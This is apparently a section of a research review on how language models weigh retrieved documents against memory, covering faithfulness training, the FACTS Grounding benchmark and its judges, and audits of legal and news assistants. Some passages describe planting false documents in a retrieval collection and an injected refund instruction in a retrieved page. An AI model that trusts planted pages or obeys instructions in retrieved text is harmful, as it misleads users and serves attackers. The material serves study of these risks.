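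False information would meet less resistance if no other page covered the subject. It could come from an attacker who wrote a plausible page, or from a shop employee who mistyped the return period on the only page about returns.

Across all 500 questions, the ranking affected accuracy more than the planted text did. With the embedding search, adding the altered versions lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 62.8%. Reranking then lowered it further, to 54.0%, because it often pushed the chunk containing the answer out of the top five. Training the answering model to be faithful can't recover an answer missing from those five chunks. A different reranker raised accuracy to 65.6%.

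GPT-4o-mini had no special training to follow documents, and such training could make planted text more dangerous. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that has the same aim as training for faithfulness but requires no training. It strengthens the document's influence on each word as the model writes. On passages with swapped answers, it raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B gave the document's answer from 70.2% to 88.2%. The researchers warn that the method can also make a model follow evidence that is wrong or deliberately altered.

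Their test gives some idea of the size of that risk, because every document in it contained a false answer. The 88.2% counts as faithfulness, but it is also the rate at which the model gave the false answer. Likewise, the gains that Context-DPO and CANOE made on ConFiQA's altered passages are increases in how often models repeat false answers. These tests included no true document alongside the false one, so the figures probably overstate the danger in a collection that contains both.

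None of these studies tested a model tuned for faithfulness on searches of a collection with planted documents. Running the same questions on the collection that Zahweh and colleagues built, before and after faithfulness training, could show whether the share of false answers rises from 3.5% as the model learns to rely on what it reads.

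## Evidence from products in use

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after travelling, but linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Contextual AI, which sells a model for RAG, cites the case in its announcement *Introducing the most grounded language model in the world* as an example of a chatbot that states a false policy even when it has the current one. This explanation is possible but unconfirmed, because Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may have remembered a rule from other airlines, misread the page or never received its text.

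Evidence from finished products covers whole systems on real tasks, which laboratory experiments rarely do. But developers seldom publish how they trained the model or what the search returned for a particular question, so auditors can rarely tell whether an error came from the model's memory, the search, or the model's reading of the search results. They can still count the wrong or unsupported answers that customers would receive.

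### Models sold for answering from documents

Contextual AI designed its Grounded Language Model (GLM) to favour retrieved text over what it learned in pretraining. The company defines a grounded model as one that answers only with relevant information from the supplied documents and declines to answer if the documents are irrelevant.

The company built its model from Meta's Llama 3, and Google Cloud's customer profile *Contextual AI* identifies the version as Llama 3.1 70B. The announcement doesn't describe the training data or method. It reports that the company's model had the best score of any model on the public half of FACTS Grounding, a benchmark described below, and on four private datasets that the company built around common failures with its customers' documents. On the private datasets, the company ranked models by Elo scores, which come from head-to-head comparisons and don't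 show how often each model was wrong.

Neither result isolates the effect of the training. That would require testing the same Llama model before and after it. Every request in FACTS Grounding can also be answered from the document supplied with it, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model declines to answer when the documents are irrelevant. Results from Contextual AI's full platform would be even harder to interpret because, according to VentureBeat, the company optimises the search, ranking and answering model together.

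According to Contextual AI's *Grounded Language Model now Generally Available*, the model distinguishes facts from commentary, which the company describes as conversational text that the sources may not fully support. Developers can switch the commentary off. This distinction resembles a source report, but it depends on whether the sources support a statement, not on whether the model used them to produce it. The model could therefore still present a remembered claim as a fact, just as it could attach a citation to one.

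Cohere trained its Command R model to answer from snippets supplied in a fixed prompt format, using a mixture of supervised and preference fine-tuning, according to its 2024 model card. The model first predicts which documents are relevant and which it will cite, then writes an answer, then repeats the answer with markers linking each passage to a document. Cohere warns that a different prompt format may reduce performance, so a developer could lose some of the benefit of the training by changing the prompt.

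IBM takes a more modular approach with its Granite models. It publishes small sets of added weights for separate jobs, including judging whether the documents can answer a question, flagging unsupported sentences and producing citations. A shop could use the first set to stop its assistant from answering a question about returns when it has retrieved only the delivery page. That set resembles the separate model that Joren and colleagues used to decide whether to show an answer.

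Salesforce describes a similar aim for SFR-RAG, a 9-billion-parameter model it trained to answer faithfully from context and to recognise irrelevant or contradictory documents. These products show that several companies think ordinary assistants are not faithful enough for business use. They are much weaker evidence about which kind of training works, because each company changed the model, the data and often the prompt format at the same time.

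### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

FACTS Grounding allows comparisons between developers because every model answers the same requests from the same documents. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,719 examples, 860 public and 859 private. People wrote the requests, which ask for answers, summaries or rewritten text based on documents about finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The documents average 2,500 tokens and reach up to 32,000. Each prompt instructs the model to use only the document.

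Language model judges check every claim in a response against the prompt, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole response fail. The judges also check whether the response adequately addresses the request, since a model could otherwise score well by writing almost nothing. For example, if a summary of a report on wind power calls wind energy "renewable and clean" but with "some challenges", it is faithful to the report but too vague to pass.

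The all-or-nothing rule makes the scores look worse than the rate of unsupported claims. Suppose that a response contains n claims, each with an independent chance q of having support in the document. The response passes with probability

P(pass) = qⁿ.

With 20 claims and q = 0.985, this is about 0.74. So a model that scores 74% could be adding only one or two unsupported claims per hundred, if its answers were that long and the judges made no mistakes.

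The judges do make mistakes, however. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, updated the benchmark with two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. The accuracy, precision and recall they report imply these counts:

| Judge | Passed, of 252 responses that people considered grounded | Passed, of 68 that people considered ungrounded |
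|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 (83%) | 35 (51%) |
| GPT-5 | 183 (73%) | 22 (32%) |

Of the responses each judge failed, people had considered more than half grounded. Gemini agreed with people 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with people 79% of the time, but it would have found no errors.

If these error rates applied to every model, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, the average of the two judges' pass rates for grounded responses. A model that made an unsupported claim in every response would still score about 42%. The rates can't be the same for every model, because two models scored well below 42%, and off-topic or vague responses, which lowered scores by only 1% to 5% in the first version of the benchmark, are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Still, a score near 75% may be much closer to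 the practical maximum than it looks.

### What the scores show about memory

The updated benchmark is one of a set of four that also includes closed-book questions and questions that require a web search. The table shows results from December 2025, in percent, for eight of the 15 models tested.

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book questions | Questions with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
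| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 66.2 |

Remembering more facts and keeping to a document appear to be largely separate abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched GPT-5 on grounding despite answering far fewer closed-book questions, while o3 had good recall but poor grounding. Across all 15 models, the correlation between closed-book and grounding scores is only about 0.33, but it is positive, so there is no sign that models that recall more facts are generally less faithful to documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book questions and five points lower on grounding, but too much else may have changed between the two models to attribute the loss to memory.

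Newer models are not always more faithful: GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. OpenAI's early reasoning models did badly in both versions of the benchmark. In the first, o1-preview scored 61.7%, while the older GPT-4o scored 78.8%. This fits the finding by Tao and colleagues that reasoning models used the supplied text less. But GPT-5 also reasons before answering and scored well, so reasoning does not necessarily make a model less faithful.

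By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). It isn't necessarily less faithful than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which led the original leaderboard with 83.6%, because the first version of the test used different judges. One of those judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had passed 56% of the responses that people considered ungrounded when using the prompt chosen for it.

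Small differences between developers' models also call for caution. Google runs the benchmark, and both judge models come from companies whose models rank at the top. In the first version, Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses about 3% higher than those of other models. A preference of that size could change the order of the leading models but would not explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-5 and o3.

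The benchmark's most important omission here is knowledge conflicts. The documents come from the web, so models may have trained on them, and nobody edited them to contradict what the models remember. An assistant that recalled "30 days" without reading a page that gave the same period would pass. Jacovi and colleagues answer that the requests are new even if the documents are not, and that all the leading models trained on large amounts of web text. Those points support using the benchmark to rank models, but not to test whether a model used the documents.

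A response fails if the model adds a remembered fact that the document doesn't contain, even if the fact is true and helpful. A low score could therefore mean that a model often falls back on memory, invents details or misreads the document, and the published score doesn't separate these causes. The benchmark also doesn't include search, irrelevant documents or documents with insufficient context.

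The search test comes closer to a real product. Every model uses the same search engine, and the researchers removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer correctly without it. But a judge only compares the final answer with the correct one. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest while running fewer searches per question (3.39) than most of the other models, perhaps because it searched well or remembered part of each answer. The difference might not matter to a user who only wants the right answer, but it would matter to a business that wants documented answers.

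### Legal research tools

Legal research is a demanding test of RAG because lawyers need both a correct answer and an authority that supports it. In the Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 prewritten questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval, then graded the answers by hand. Some questions asked about legal doctrine or the law in a particular place, while others contained a false premise.

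"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" graded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and graded its factual claims as grounded in a valid source, misgrounded (the cited source does not support the claim) or ungrounded (no source is cited). The paper counted incorrect or misgrounded answers as hallucinations. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%.

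Tools with low hallucination rates were not always useful. Lexis+ AI gave accurate and grounded answers to 65% of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or refusals more than 60% of the time. The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the companies did not disclose enough about their systems for the researchers to run the same model with and without it.

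Misgrounded answers are the category most likely to include remembered claims presented as if they came from a source. A tool could state a legal rule from memory and cite a case that the search returned. But a tool that misread the case would produce the same error, and an auditor who saw only the answer and the citation could not tell which had happened. The category also excludes remembered claims that their citations do support, since those answers count as successes.

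It can be hard to tell whether an error came from a model's training or from a document it retrieved. Lexis+ AI, for example, described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The model could easily have learned the test in training, since it had been in force for 30 years, but it could just as easily have retrieved one of the many older cases that apply it. If it was repeating a retrieved case, training it to be more faithful to its documents would not have helped.

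One of the questions with false premises was why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. A tool can correct the user only if the search finds a document that lists the votes or the model remembers them. A model that has learned to ignore its memory would depend entirely on the search.

The products have changed since the researchers tested them in 2024, so the rates are not a guide to current versions. The method is still useful because it checks separately whether an answer is true and whether its citation supports it.

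### Assistants that answer questions about the news

For news questions, by contrast, a model's memory is often out of date and the right answer depends on recent pages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) reports on a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists assessed about 3,000 answers from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment and missing context.

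They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common. 31% of answers had serious ones, including missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. These figures overlap because an answer could have more than one problem. Gemini did worst by a wide margin, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

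The sourcing figure does not measure how often the assistants answered from memory, because it also counts citation errors in answers drawn from retrieved pages. An assistant might read the right article but fail to cite it, or cite a page that reports the same event but not the particular claim. The figure probably also includes some recalled claims with a citation added afterwards, but the study does not show how many.

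Outdated answers are a better sign of memory. When broadcasters asked who the Pope was, several assistants named Francis, who had died in April 2025 and been succeeded before the tests began. Francis had been Pope for 12 years, so most training text about who was Pope would name him, while a search for recent news would have returned many pages about his successor. The assistants plausibly relied on memory despite the search results, but they may instead have retrieved an old page or not searched at all. Repeating the question and saving the search results would show which happened, and the companies could do this more easily than outside auditors.

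The audits of legal tools and news assistants used different questions and definitions of error, so their error rates are not comparable. The news study also used questions about current events, where a model's fixed memory is least useful. A shop with a few pages that rarely change might see far fewer errors of this kind, at least until it changed a policy such as its return period.

### What developers' rules say about a conflicting page

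Benchmark prompts can restrict a model to the document, but users of a general-purpose assistant may not specify this, so the assistant needs a rule for ordinary requests. Some developers publish guidelines for how their models should behave, but these tend to cover commands in retrieved text more directly than false information.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat text from files, web pages and other tools as untrusted data, and instructions in that text have no authority. If a retrieved page contains an instruction to offer every customer a refund, the assistant should not follow it. The rule doesn't cover factual claims, so it doesn't determine whether the assistant should believe a page that gives a 14-day return period.

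Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers belief in more detail. Under it, the model should use judgement about its sources of information. For instance, it may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of low-quality websites. This fits Pham and Tran's case against any fixed ranking of memory and documents. Using such judgement is also much harder than copying from a page, since the model has to estimate how reliable the page is.

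Both companies let businesses narrow what an assistant does, within limits. A shop could therefore tell its assistant to answer only from the shop's own pages, and the assistant should then answer 14 days even if it remembers 30. The developers' general rules on honesty would also favour telling the customer about a conflict that might matter.

FACTS Grounding is stricter, requiring a model to leave out external knowledge "even if conflicting with the context document". A response that added "this page may be out of date" based on the model's memory would therefore probably fail. That penalty is reasonable for testing whether a model follows an instruction to use only the document, but a developer who trained a model to maximise the score would also be training it not to warn customers about an outdated page.
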